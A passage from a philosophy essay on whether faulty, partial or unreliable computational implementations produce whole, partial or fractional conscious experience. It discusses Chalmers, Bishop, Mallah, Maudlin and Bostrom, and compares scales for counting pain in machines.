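
Chalmers had already said that a piece of matter could have more than one mind, as when a future computer runs two complex AI programs at the same time. He suggests ascribing a mind to a pair of a system and a CSA that it implements. Shagrir thinks that the extra minds would be deluded and have no effect on anything, and that this makes it doubtful that computation suffices for a mind. He considers two ways to exclude the second automaton, and neither works well. Scheutz proposed counting only automata that are no more complex than the one that captures the system's entire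 causal structure. In this case that automaton is a machine with three voltage levels, and anything that implements it also implements the other two automata. One could instead require particular physical inputs and outputs, such as movements of an arm made of flesh, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same computation as a human.

Both of Shagrir's automata are fully implemented, even though they share the same voltages. Nothing in Chalmers's account would justify counting each as half a mind when adding up experiences. If both are of the right kind to have a mind, there are two whole minds.

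### The near miss

Chalmers requires a conditional for every transition in the specification. A CSA with n two-valued components has 2^n total states, and each needs a correct successor. With 20 components there are about a million states, and with 300 there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine will ever visit most of these states, and a real machine would probably go wrong in some of them. Mallah gives the example of a computer with a fuse that blows in a certain set of states.

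Taken literally, the definition implies that such a computer doesn't implement its program. Chalmers writes that if some transitions lack a physical counterpart, there is "a very clear sense in which the FSA is not fully implemented". He doesn't explain partial implementation or give a scale for measuring degrees of implementation, though the word "fully" might seem to leave room for them.

Chalmers leaves some of the requirements loose. The strong conditionals have to hold "in all (or perhaps most) situations", and he is undecided about whether to exclude extraordinary circumstances in a system's surroundings. He also says that not every physical state has to be mapped, and his 1993 definition makes this exception for states that the system can't reach from certain starting points. He leaves open whether the conditionals may fail at the end of a finite run. Each of these would make it easier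 for an imperfect system to count as an implementation, but a system that counted would still implement the computation fully.

If "most" means more than half, the condition is very easy to meet. The unreliable switches both act correctly at about 90% of pulses, so they would implement the counter, although their chance of getting through 100 pulses without an error is about one in 28,500. A brain with the same reliability would satisfy every conditional most of the time but almost never complete a long stretch of the intended processing. If we read the condition as "all", no brain qualifies. A stricter threshold, such as 99.9999%, would include good computers and exclude the switches, but Chalmers gives no reason to choose any particular threshold.

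Excluding extraordinary circumstances raises a similar problem. Even reliable switches stop when the power fails, so we have to exclude power cuts. But the more situations we exclude, the easier the test is to pass. If we excluded everything except the conditions that actually occurred, Putnam's rock would go through its states reliably too. Of the two objections to counting it as an implementation, only its lack of counterparts for the unvisited states would remain.

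A near miss can also be treated as a full implementation of a different computation. Suppose the left switch works normally except that, once up, it never comes down. From 00 the pair goes 01, 10, 11, 10, 11. It violates only one of the counter's four conditionals, the one for 11, so it doesn't implement the counter. But it perfectly implements a machine whose left digit records whether two pulses have arrived yet. Schweizer used a faulty adding machine to argue that error exists only relative to a standard that people choose. Chalmers can agree that the word "fault" expresses our purposes and still hold that which rules the switches follow is an objective fact.

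This option fits his account well, since he already holds that every system implements some computation. It even extends to random errors, because Chalmers says that simple changes to the definition would cover probabilistic automata. It also moves the problem of the near miss away from implementation. He holds that there is a class of automata such that anything that implements one of them has a mind. If the class contained only the exact automaton of one healthy brain, the smallest change in how one neuron responds might abolish the person's mind. Nobody believes this, so the class must include a great many similar automata. (He thinks the relevant level of description for a brain is probably that of neurons or something coarser. A coarser level would make some changes irrelevant, but the same question would arise about changes at that level.)

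On this view, a slightly faulty brain might have a slightly different experience from a healthy brain, or lack some of the contents. It wouldn't have a smaller quantity of the same experience, because it would completely implement an automaton that produces an experience of its own. If the 500 subjects on bad hardware implement automata that produce pain, there are 500 pains, even if they differ a little from those on sound hardware. If their automata don't produce pain, there are none, and nothing in the account would give a total of 150.

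But we now need to know which similar automata produce which experiences, and a definition of implementation can't tell us. Mallah makes a start with the idea of "closely related" computations. He suggests that a computation that halts for some inputs, like the computer with the fuse, might have the same consciousness as one that works for all of them. He also gives an example of how the idea could go wrong. Suppose a row of switches happens to show the right answer to a hard problem, and if the problem had been different, Bob would have come by and reset them correctly. With Bob's help, the switches would match a real calculation on every input, although he never actually comes by. Mallah regards this match as trivial, because any switches anywhere could have happened to show that answer. So two computations can agree on what actually happens and still differ greatly in the respect that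 matters for consciousness, which Mallah doesn't define in general.

Chalmers's treatment of virtual memory suggests a way to allow for degrees while keeping implementation a yes-or-no matter. He proposes that the computer implements a complex combinatorial-state automaton in the ordinary way, and that this automaton stands in some purely mathematical relation to the simpler one we had in mind. He doesn't apply this to faulty machines, but one could say that a faulty brain fully implements its own automaton, and that only the resemblance between this abstract automaton and the healthy brain's is a matter of degree.

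The comparison doesn't remove the reason for considering fractional experience. Twelve other sets of rules for the two switches differ from the counter's in a single transition, and changing all four transitions one at a time, one for each state, turns the counter into a machine whose switches never move. A mind's automaton can be made inert in the same way, though the chain of changes is enormously longer. Somewhere along that chain, the system no longer has any experience. Either a single changed transition takes it from a whole experience to none, or the boundary is indeterminate, or the experience dwindles on the way. Someone who takes the third option still has to say whether it dwindles in content, intensity or quantity.

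## Unused parts, recorded runs and the partial brain

As a system's computation falls apart, its experience might simply get weaker, so that a bad headache becomes a mild one before it disappears. Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) argues that this can't happen while the brain goes on working as before. (*Qualia* are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red.) Chalmers aimed the argument at people who think a silicon copy of a brain would feel nothing, but Bishop later used the same reasoning against computationalism. Mallah's answer to Bishop leads to the view that an incomplete implementation produces partial content, with some parts of the experience missing and the rest fully present.

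### Fading qualia

Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game, watching bright red and yellow uniforms among shouting fans, with a throbbing headache. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that a robot with a silicon copy of his brain would behave just as he does but experience nothing. Surgeons could turn him into this robot by replacing his neurons with equivalent chips, one at a time. The parts would affect one another in the same pattern at every stage, so he would keep cheering and complaining about his headache.

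If the robot at the end experiences nothing, experience must disappear during the replacement. It might disappear suddenly, when the surgeons replace one particular neuron. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because we could then make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching between a neuron and its chip, and no known fundamental law of nature contains such a jump. Otherwise experience fades gradually, and partway through there is a person he calls Joe, who sees pale pink where Chalmers sees bright red, hears the crowd as a distant rumble and has only a twinge of headache. But Joe's brain works the same way as Chalmers's, so he still judges that the uniforms are bright red and that his head is throbbing. He is therefore wrong about almost everything he experiences, even though he is rational and paying attention.

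Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that the chips support the same experiences as the neurons. Experience fades when people fall asleep, but so do their abilities. Some people with brain damage deny that they are blind, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Searle suggested that the person might be privately horrified to find himself going blind while his mouth went on describing a red object. Chalmers replies that some process in the brain would have to correspond to the horror, and every process in Joe's brain matches one in a man who is enjoying the game.

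He presents this as a plausibility argument and admits that someone could still believe in Joe. The argument also relies on the judgements of a brain that is half silicon, which someone who doubts that silicon can be conscious has little reason to trust.

### Bishop's two robots

Chalmers's chips can do everything the neurons could have done. Bishop asks what would happen if we kept only what a system actually does on one occasion.

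Bishop compares two robots that look at a red square the whole time and keep reporting its colour. The first, R1, runs a program that copies the organisation of a conscious being in fine detail, and we are to suppose that it has a bright red experience. The second, R2, goes through the same states only under a mapping like Putnam's onto some open system. Bishop deletes the branches of R1's program that R1 doesn't take, one at a time, until only a single line of steps remains. He regards the result as a copy of R2.

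Each robot in the series is the same as the one before it, minus some states that the earlier robot never entered. If counterfactuals matter to experience, one of these deletions must weaken the robot's experience of red or remove it. Bishop finds it implausible that states a robot never enters could affect what it experiences, and he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience.

Mallah's *The partial brain thought experiment* restates the argument in terms of parts. It starts with an artificial brain and replaces its components, one at a time, with components that go through a predetermined series of states and ignore the signals they receive. We could do this to the two-bit counter by driving the left switch with clockwork that raises the lever at the second pulse and lowers it at the fourth. Starting from 00, the counter would still go through 01, 10 and 11 and back to 00. But if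 it had started at 01, the first pulse would have taken it to 00, whereas a working counter would have gone to 10.

If differences of this kind can't affect experience, computationalists have to drop the counterfactual condition, and the triviality argument applies in full again. Chalmers's other main safeguard, the requirement that each component has its own region of space, isn't enough to block it. As a rock warms in the sun, its left and right halves each go through a series of states without repeating one. We can map the first five states of the left half to 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 and those of the right half to 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. Under this mapping, the rock counts from 0 to 3 in binary and starts again, with a separate part for each digit. If R1 sees red because of its program, a rock with enough parts would see red too.

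The argument has a gap, though, because even after all the deletions, R1 is still a computer in which each state causes the next. R2's states match R1's only because somebody wrote a mapping from a record of R1's run, and deleting branches from a program doesn't produce such a mapping. So one could agree with Bishop that unused branches are irrelevant and still deny that a rock sees red, if some other condition, perhaps on what causes each step, could exclude the rock.

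### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers replied, in comments that Mallah quotes, that the fading qualia argument doesn't work for Bishop's series because it depends on Joe keeping all his beliefs while his experience fades. Deleting the unused branches would turn the system into a wind-up toy that can do only one thing. Chalmers thinks this would plausibly destroy its beliefs a little at a time, leaving no rational subject to be wrong about his experience.

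Bishop had tried to block this reply. Suppose that R1 stores its camera image in a memory called a frame store, and damage to the connection between the two leaves the memory permanently showing a red square. R1 will now report a red square whatever is in front of it. But it runs the same program on the same data as when a real red square was there, so its experience should be the same, like that of a person hallucinating red. Bishop concludes that a lack of sensitivity to input can't affect experience.

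Chalmers answers that this robot resembles a blind person, whose internal processes could still respond to other signals. The damage removes an input but, unlike Bishop's deletions, leaves all the program's branches in place. This seems right, so we can't draw conclusions about the deletions from the frame store. It is still odd, however, that unused branches should matter, which was Bishop's original intuition. Chalmers admits that it is hard at first to see how they could, but he says it is also hard to see how any physical property could affect consciousness. He thinks some of the relevant properties may be *dispositions*, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

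Mallah finds the reply reasonable but incomplete. Suppose the surgeons begin with the visual areas of the brain and leave until last the areas that form beliefs about one's own experience. The belief areas still work normally and receive their usual signals, so it seems the person will still believe that he sees red after his visual areas have become clockwork. The reply succeeds only if a belief about an experience disappears no later than the experience does. Chalmers could say that a belief about red consists partly in connections to visual areas that would have responded to other colours, but that is a substantial claim, and he would need to argue for it.

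Mallah also points out that an opponent of computationalism could use the same reply. Someone who thinks that only neurons support minds could say that silicon chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving his behaviour. If Chalmers can say this about clockwork parts, his opponent can seemingly say it about chips, and then the original argument is no longer convincing either.

### The partial brain

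Mallah's own answer is that a conscious system can be wrong about its experience, and that this is clearest when nothing replaces the missing parts. He imagines removing pieces of a brain one by one, while the rest receives from outside exactly the signals that the missing pieces would have sent, called boundary signals. For the counter, we would remove the right switch and send the left one signals that stand for down, up, down, up at four successive pulses. The left lever would still rise at the second pulse and drop at the fourth.

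Near the end of the process only a tiny piece of brain is left, and nobody thinks a few neurons could have a person's whole experience, so the experience can't stay the same throughout. It is also implausible that the experience vanishes all at once. Mallah concludes that less and less of it remains, and that the subject can never notice the loss because the remaining parts do exactly what they would have done in a whole brain.

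He illustrates this with a person who adds 23 and 45 in his head. The intact brain gets 68 and notes that it didn't have to carry a one. If the parts that deal with the units are removed, the partial brain adds 2_ to 4_ and gets 6_. It also notes that it didn't have to carry a one, because the boundary signals indicate that there is nothing to carry. It doesn't know that 3 plus 5 is 8, but its knowledge of the tens is as definite as before. It takes itself to have added two two-digit numbers and has no way of finding out otherwise.

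In the same way, a partial brain that had lost its visual system but kept its beliefs about experience would believe that it could see. Mallah treats Bishop's series as a series of smaller and smaller partial brains, because for the remaining sound parts, a clockwork component is just one way of supplying boundary signals. R1 loses its experience piece by piece and never notices. In a later paper, Mallah rejects the assumption that a change the subject can't notice leaves the experience as it was. He gives the everyday example that we see the centre of our visual field in much more detail than the edges, and most of us rarely notice.

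The partial brain doesn't prove that clockwork parts contribute nothing to experience. Everyone agrees that a missing part contributes nothing, but Bishop claims that a part which goes through the right states contributes as much as the original. Mallah assumes that it doesn't. Mallah claims only that his account is a consistent possibility, which is enough to answer Bishop, who was trying to rule out any such possibility.

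Mallah accepts that computationalists then lose the fading qualia argument. Someone who believes that only neurons feel can then say that each chip removes some of the contents of Joe's experience without making his colours paler, and that his remaining neurons can't detect the loss.

It also matters where the boundary signals come from. Mallah allows that someone might predict them, if the brain is artificial and its workings are known, or that they might be right by extreme luck. If a computer predicts them by simulating the missing parts, those parts of the computation are running in the computer. A computationalist might then have to say that the whole experience is still there, spread over the brain and the computer. Signals that come from luck or from a recording of an earlier run avoid this complication.

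Partial content doesn't require degrees of implementation. The left switch and its boundary signals fully implement a smaller machine, with one component that changes whenever the input is 1. Likewise, a partial brain fully implements a smaller automaton than the original brain did. Chalmers could therefore accept partial content and still treat implementation as yes-or-no, as long as his class of mind-producing automata includes some that produce only part of an ordinary experience.

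### Maudlin's idle machines

Bishop's argument has a predecessor that concerns parts which never move at all. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argues that a computational theory of consciousness leads to a contradiction, which he derives from three claims:

- *Sufficiency.* For a toothache, say, there is a program such that any machine that runs it through a certain series of steps has that toothache.
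- *Necessity.* A system can have a toothache only if it is performing some computation that isn't trivial.
- *Supervenience.* Two systems with exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it. An inert object that doesn't interact with a system can therefore make no difference to what the system feels.

In support of supervenience, he points out that experiences happen at particular times, such as a toothache at 12:05, and that stimulating certain brain areas produces pain at the time of stimulation.

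In *Conscious Computations*, Hardcastle describes Maudlin's machine as a moving apparatus with a hose that can fill an empty tank, empty a full one by knocking out its stopper, or leave a tank alone. The tanks replace the tape in a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time. An ordinary version of the machine, called Klara, moves back and forth along the row of tanks as its program requires. Suppose that one of Klara's runs produces a toothache. Someone records what Klara does during this run, then reorders the tanks so that an arm can do the same things in a single pass. This simpler machine, called Olympia, can reproduce only the recorded run.

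Olympia's activity is so simple that it hardly counts as a computation, so by the necessity claim Olympia has no toothache. Maudlin then adds idle copies of Klara. As Muhlestein (2013) explains in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, there is one beside each of Olympia's conditional states, ready to take over if the input is different. The enlarged machine meets the counterfactual condition, so it runs the program, and by the sufficiency claim it has a toothache. But the input is as expected and no Klara ever moves, so by the supervenience claim the Klaras can't have added a toothache. Jamming the connections to the Klaras would remove the toothache without changing anything the machine does.

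Computationalism includes only the sufficiency claim, so a computationalist can give up necessity and say that Olympia had the toothache all along. But this concedes Bishop's main point, since Olympia is little more than a recording. Hardcastle replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness survives once we separate them.

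Mallah keeps the counterfactual condition and accepts that idle machinery can matter. He thinks if-then relationships and feedback loops are just the kind of thing consciousness would depend on, and that we shouldn't treat an idle part as absent. An idle part obeys the laws of motion even when the forces on it cancel out. A jammed part does too, so this can't explain why the jam should remove a toothache. It does show that a jam changes something physical, even though all the movements stay the same.

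Mallah doesn't think every idle part matters. Suppose an external monitor would force a computer back onto a fixed script if it ever departed from it, but the computer never does. Together, the computer and monitor wouldn't respond correctly if events had gone differently. Mallah excludes the monitor from the mapping and treats its actions as a fixed series of inputs, which leaves an ordinary computer following its own rules. So adding the monitor presumably takes nothing away from the computer's experience. Olympia is different because, without the Klaras, what remains doesn't follow the program's rules.

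Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, wants to avoid giving idle parts any role. Superfluous structure, such as the Klaras, does nothing during a computation but seems to be needed for it. Klein suggests that computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the implementing material. Extra structure is then unnecessary, and a system can run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them. On this view, the counter with its left switch jammed down could count as running the program during a single pulse from 00 to 01, but not over a full cycle.

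On Klein's approach the Klaras are irrelevant, and what matters is whether Olympia's own moving parts have the right dispositions. A follower of Klein could say that they don't, because Olympia's arm empties a tank when its turn comes, whereas Klara empties the same tank in response to what is in the other tanks. Clockwork parts in a brain could fail for the same reason. This requirement might be the extra condition that Bishop's critics need to exclude the rock, and it applies only to active parts.

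### When half of the parts are replaying

Suppose half the parts in the brain of the man at the basketball game are now clockwork, including all of his visual areas. The parts that produce his headache and his beliefs about his experience are intact. He says that the uniforms are bright red and that his head hurts.

If Bishop is right that unused capacities can't matter, and computationalism is true, then the man sees the uniforms and has his headache in full. But then a rock could have both experiences, and Bishop would give up computationalism. Mallah would say the man has a full headache but sees nothing, and Mallah then has to accept that a sane and attentive person can be wrong about whether he sees. Chalmers's reply implies that the man has lost some of his beliefs along with some of his experience, even though he talks as before. It doesn't settle whether the red has faded or disappeared.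 Klein's view seems to agree with Mallah's if the clockwork lacks the right dispositions.

Maudlin's supervenience claim applies only to systems with exactly the same physical activity, so it doesn't settle the case. Clockwork that raises a lever has different internal activity from a switch that responds to its neighbour. If we had only jammed visual parts that happened to be idle, the claim would imply that the man's experience was unchanged.

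These answers matter if we want to add up suffering. Suppose that the 500 subjects on bad hardware all say they are in pain, and that the fault is that some parts only replay a recording. On Mallah's view, the total depends on which parts those are. If the parts responsible for pain are sound in every subject, there are 500 full pains. If those parts are replaying in 350 of the subjects, there are 150. The total would be the same if all 500 felt 0.3 of a pain, but here 150 subjects are in full pain and the other 350 feel none, and we can't tell them apart by asking.

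### Faults that leave nothing out

Partial content fits the case of the man at the game well because his clockwork parts all deal with vision. If surgeons instead replaced half of his neurons at random, each content of his experience would keep about half of its machinery. The sum divides into tens and units, but it isn't clear what the two halves of a throb would be. Someone could argue that a headache has many tiny contents, each depending on a few neurons. These contents would still disappear suddenly, one at a time, but it would be much less strange if replacing one neuron removed a tiny content than if it removed a whole field of vision.

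The other possibility is that the headache itself changes. Mallah allows for this when he says the remaining consciousness might become more "fuzzy" as parts are removed, instead of each piece being either present or absent. He thinks the subject wouldn't notice that either. But a fuzzy headache is a different or weaker headache, much like the one Joe was supposed to have, rather than partial content.

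Some faults don't remove anything. The slow counter has both of its switches, and each responds to the other, but a little late. If a brain had a similar fault, the person's experience might be slightly different, but we shouldn't expect any particular content to be missing. A contrived mapping is even further from the cases that Mallah describes, because the problem lies in how we match the parts to the computation, and the parts themselves may be fine.

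Knowing that a subject has only some of the usual contents also doesn't tell us how much there is of those contents. Mallah treats the amount of a computation as a separate question. He needs to answer it for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch and some branches must count for more than others. He suggests that the amount might be proportional to the number of independent implementations, or that physically larger parts might count for more. Two subjects could therefore have the same contents in different amounts.

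The unreliable switches are the hardest case for partial content. On some runs neither switch makes a mistake. No part is missing or replaying a recording, because each switch responds to the other and merely had some chance of failing to. If a brain built from such parts had a headache without any of them making an error, a defender of partial content couldn't point to anything the headache lacked, but could say that the experience was complete however unreliable the parts were. Bostrom, who also thinks that computation depends on the dispositions of a system's parts, says instead that there would be less of the experience.

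## Unreliable parts and Bostrom's fractional quantity of experience

Bostrom's discussion of unreliable parts starts from a question about copies. If two brains are in exactly the same physical state, and either alone would have a headache, are there two headaches that feel the same or only one? He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification, and he defends Duplication.

Bostrom argues against Unification mostly from its implications. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks cosmological data suggest, then chance processes somewhere produce a brain in every possible state, whatever we do. On Unification, torturing someone would add no pain to the world, because that exact pain would exist anyway. We would also lose a good explanation of how we learn from observation. In an infinite universe, some deluded astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation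 as 3.1 kelvin when it is really 2.7. We can trust our reading of 2.7 because far more observers get that result. But if identical experiences merged into one, the right reading would be no more common than the wrong one.

### Splitting one computer into two

If a copy adds an experience, the new experience should begin at some point in the copying. To find that point, Bostrom imagines a conscious computer made of copper wires. We draw an imaginary plane lengthwise through a wire, insert a sheet of insulation along the plane, and pull the halves apart. If we do the same to every gate and memory cell, we get two computers running the same program.

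The imaginary plane changes nothing, and pulling apart two halves that are already insulated only moves them. So the second experience must begin when we put in the insulation. Before that, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would flow through the lower half instead. Afterwards, each half would respond separately to its own inputs. The two halves carry the same signals throughout, and the insulation affects only what they would do if their inputs differed.

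We could insulate one component at a time. Bostrom thinks that once a large enough stretch of circuitry runs in duplicate for long enough, it completely duplicates a part of the experience. The copy is another case of partial content.

Alternatively, we could put a very thin sheet through every component at once and slowly thicken it. Bostrom treats the leaky sheet in each component as a device that lets each signal across with some probability. If these devices settle permanently into position, the circuit is again insulated in some parts and not in others. But if they keep changing at random, no part is better insulated than any other. Bostrom wonders whether there would then be 1.78 experiences, or no fact about whether there were one or two. He points out that a single computer with unreliable parts raises the same puzzle, so we can't avoid it by rejecting Duplication.

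### Three kinds of perfect run

An AND gate should output 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule 95% of the time and otherwise picks an output at random. A computer made of such gates will usually go wrong somewhere. He focuses on the rare run in which every gate happens to give the correct output.

In one case, each gate contains a reliable core and a chance device that sometimes disconnects the core and supplies a random output. In some perfect runs, no device ever disconnects its core. Bostrom borrows Klein's idea that implementation depends on dispositions, and says the computer implements the program in these runs because every core has the right disposition and acts on it.

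In other perfect runs, some devices disconnect their cores, but the random outputs happen to be right. Bostrom says that the computer then only mimics the program. One could take a milder view and compare the disconnected cores to the missing parts of Mallah's partial brain, with the right boundary signals occurring by chance. The subject would then lose only the contents that depended on those cores. Neither view needs a fractional quantity, since each part of the experience is either present or absent.

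The remaining possibility is a gate that has no core. Its only disposition is to give the right output with probability 0.99 and the wrong one with probability 0.01, whatever its inputs. When every such gate gives the right output, we can't say that some worked properly while others were lucky. Since the gates are all in the same position, either every part of the experience is there or none is, and we can't say that the subject keeps the headache and loses the music.

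Bostrom considers a series of such computers, ranging from one whose gates are always right to one whose gates give random outputs, which are right half the time. The fully reliable computer implements the program. Computers very close to it in reliability must implement it too, because real components are slightly unreliable. The computer with random gates doesn't implement the program, even if every output happens to be correct. If there were a sharp cut-off in between, a tiny change in the gates' reliability would take the system from the whole experience to none, even though the gates gave exactly the same outputs on both runs. Bostrom finds this implausible and concludes that experience varies smoothly with reliability.

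Bostrom thinks the quantity of experience varies. A system in the middle of the series might produce 0.85 minds, all of whose experiences would feel just as they do in a whole one. He considers calling this dimension "intensity" but thinks the word misleading, since an intense pain feels different from a mild one. He doesn't argue separately that the headache couldn't simply get milder, but he could use Chalmers's case of Joe to do so. In a perfect run, the gates that produce the subject's judgements give the outputs they would give in a sound machine, so the subject would still judge the headache to be just as bad. Bostrom also allows that there might be no fact about whether the middle systems implement the program, and suggests that we could then make our concept of a mind more precise by allowing fractions.

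Bostrom answers the objection that an experience either occurs or doesn't by pointing out that Duplication already allows one, two or more experiences of the same kind, so their number isn't a yes-or-no matter. His claim is about how much experience there is in systems that have some, a quantity he compares to the length of a stick. There may still be a sharp line between those systems and systems with none.

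Bostrom holds that when a pain goes from 1 unit to 0.3 and feels the same, there is less pain in exactly the sense in which there is less when one subject has a pain that two subjects had before. The comparison clarifies what kind of quantity he has in mind, but it helps less with fractions than with whole numbers, because we can count two pains by finding two brains and have nothing to count when there is 0.3 of a pain.

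Still, fractions could have practical consequences. Bostrom thinks that Duplication gets part of its meaning from its implications for ethics and evidence, and we could extend this to fractions. Suppose you know that you are running either on a sound computer or on one that produces 0.3 of the same experience. If your confidence in each option should be proportional to the amount of experience it produces, you should be about 77% confident that you are on the sound computer (1 divided by 1.3). But we could do this calculation only if we already knew the fraction.

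### From 0.98 of a pain to almost none

Bostrom doesn't say how to determine the fractional quantity of experience. He says that a perfectly reliable computer produces one mind, that a computer made of pure randomisers produces none, and that the quantity varies smoothly in between. Many scales fit this description. The following example isn't Bostrom's.

Let r be the probability that a gate gives the right output, and suppose that an experience takes 1,000 steps, each performed by one gate. If r is 0.99, all 1,000 steps go right in about one run in 23,000 (0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004). There are at least three natural ways to say how much experience such a run contains.

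- *The share of the time that the gate follows its rule, 2r − 1.* A gate that is right 99% of the time has the same probabilities as one that follows its rule 98% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, since half of the tosses come out right. This gives 0.98.
- *Channel capacity.* This is the standard measure in information theory of how much of each bit gets through a noisy connection. If we think of the right output as the message and the actual output as what arrives, the formula is 1 + r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r), which gives 0.92.
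- *The probability of the whole run, r^N, where N is the number of steps.* This gives 0.00004.

| Chance that each gate is right (r) | 2r − 1 | Channel capacity | r^1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.00004 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 | about 10^-125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | about 10^-301 |

All three scales are smooth and start at one whole experience. The third never quite reaches zero, but the difference is negligible. If the 500 subjects on bad hardware all run on gates with an r of 0.99, and each has had a run without errors, they have 490 pains in total on the first scale, 460 on the second and about 0.02 on the third. Someone choosing between helping them and helping the 200 subjects on sound hardware should help the 500 according to either of the first two scales, and the 200 according to the third.

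Oddly, the scale r^N implies that a long experience can contain much less pain than either of its halves. If a two-minute headache takes 1,000 steps, each minute takes 500 and contains about 0.0066 of a minute's pain, but the whole headache contains only 0.00004 of two minutes' pain. The scale also seems to confuse the amount of experience with the chance of completing a run, which determines how often such a subject will exist but needn't affect how much experience there is when one does. On the other hand, if running a program means being reliable at the whole program, r^N measures this better than the reliability of a single gate does.

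The other two scales depend on what we count as a component. Two NOT gates in a row flip a signal and then flip it back. If each gate is right 99% of the time, the pair passes on the right signal about 98% of the time, counting the rare cases where two errors cancel out. If we treat the pair as one component, 2r − 1 falls from 0.98 to 0.96 and the channel capacity falls from 0.92 to 0.86, though nothing physical has changed. A defender of either scale would have to say which way of dividing the system into components is right.

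The scale also affects whether fractional experience could matter in practice. On the first scale, 0.3 of a pain requires gates that are right only 65% of the time, and the chance that such gates complete 1,000 steps without error is about one in 10^187. For an even chance of a perfect run, the gates must be right 99.93% of the time, which gives 0.9986 of a pain. Fractions noticeably below 1 would therefore occur only in runs too unlikely to happen in practice. On the scale r^N, the computer with an even chance of a perfect run would produce half a pain every time it succeeded. The partly insulated computer doesn't depend on unlikely runs, because both halves carry the same signals and the program runs correctly whether or not any signals cross between them.

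Bostrom's argument also applies only to perfect runs. With gates that are right 99% of the time, an average run of 1,000 steps contains ten errors, and he doesn't say how much experience such a run would produce. Anyone adding up the welfare of real machines would mostly be dealing with imperfect runs.

Physical size, as well as reliability, might affect the quantity of experience. The online post *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena* asks whether a computer that is twice as thick produces twice as much experience. Two flat computers stuck together face to face make one thick computer, which can be peeled apart again into two thin ones. The post considers it reasonable to credit someone simulated on both thin computers with double the experience of someone simulated on a single one. By Bostrom's reasoning, the thick computer has only one experience until something insulates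 its halves from each other, since dividing them with an imaginary plane makes no difference. But if thickness counts, as Mallah suggested physical size might, the thick computer already had the larger amount and the insulation added nothing. We would then need a scale that combined size with reliability, and Bostrom's argument doesn't help with that either.

### Whether a lucky run is a run at all

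Schweizer counts a perfect run as a whole implementation however unlikely it was. If that is right, every perfect run produces one whole experience and there are no fractions. But the same would be true of a computer made of pure randomisers, which would have given any output in response to any input. A computationalist who accepts the counterfactual condition can't allow this. Nor can a computationalist demand perfect reliability, because no real computer or brain has it. The line has to be somewhere in Bostrom's series, and he seems right that any exact place for it looks arbitrary. (One could also say that noisy gates perfectly implement a different, probabilistic computation, but then we would need to know what running that computation feels like.)

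A weaker point in the argument is the distinction between gates with a core and gates without one. Suppose a gate has a reliable core that a chance device disconnects 2% of the time. This gate is right 99% of the time, like the gate without a core, so from outside we couldn't distinguish computers built from the two kinds of gate. In a perfect run of 1,000 steps on gates with cores, about ten outputs will on average be lucky guesses, and only about one perfect run in 26,000 will contain none. So Bostrom has to say that nearly all the perfect runs on these gates are mere mimicry, or at least leave gaps in the experience, whereas every perfect run on the gates without cores produces a fraction of the whole experience.

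This is consistent, since he thinks that a part's dispositions matter as well as its outputs. But it means that fractional experience requires gates whose unreliability has no further explanation inside them. Errors in ordinary electronic parts do have explanations, such as heat or a stray electric charge. If we describe a gate finely enough, something in it may always play the role of the chance device. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the gate's exact state determines every output, and "right with probability 0.99" only describes how often the favourable states occur.

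Bostrom could answer that the gate is the smallest part the program specifies, so at that level it has one probabilistic disposition and its insides don't matter. He would then need to explain why we should ignore the insides of a coreless gate when he uses the insides of the other gate to tell a real run from a lucky one. Quantum processes may provide gates that are probabilistic at every level, and his argument applies to those unchanged. For ordinary faulty hardware, partial content may often be the better description.

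### Whether smooth causes need smooth effects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, support Bostrom's rejection of a sharp cut-off, arguing that there could be 7/8 of a conscious subject, or 1.34 subjects. They point out that, except in quantum cases, even apparently sudden changes such as water freezing or a beam snapping have intermediate states if we look closely enough. They therefore think that anyone who claims a conscious subject always appears in an instant needs a powerful argument. They add that a number can be intermediate, such as exactly 0.3589, without being indeterminate, or the reverse.

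Their argument against jumps leaves both possibilities open, so it supports only part of what Bostrom says. They also discuss gradual changes such as the development of an embryo into a newborn child, in which the character of the experience presumably changes too. Bostrom sets such cases aside for this reason, along with falling asleep and going under anaesthetic. A person falling asleep might have less of the same experience, a poorer experience, or both.

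At least one scientific theory implies sudden jumps. Schwitzgebel and Nelson mention integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how far a system's parts work as a unified whole. Its mathematics always gives a whole number of subjects, so a tiny difference in structure can greatly change how many there are. Schwitzgebel and Nelson count this against the theory, but it shows that a cut-off can follow from a general principle rather than being chosen arbitrarily.

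A more general objection to reasoning from smooth causes to smooth effects comes from Sebastián and Martínez (2024), who direct it at Chalmers in *Gradualism, bifurcation and fading qualia*. They point out that the state in which a system settles, which is usually what interests us, can change abruptly after an infinitesimal change in what it depends on. In their example, the vividness of an experience, H, changes over time according to the equation dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵, where L stands for the number of active neurons. As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the level at which vividness settles falls from 1 to about 0.71. If L falls any further, that level no longer exists and vividness drops to zero.

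Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that they give no positive reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. He adds that even in their example H takes every intermediate value as it falls, and that the equation doesn't determine whether it falls quickly. The example fits Bostrom's series even less well. On a run without errors, the gates give the same outputs whatever their reliability, so no process during the run would collapse suddenly as reliability decreases across the series. Experience could jump only if it depended directly on the reliability itself.

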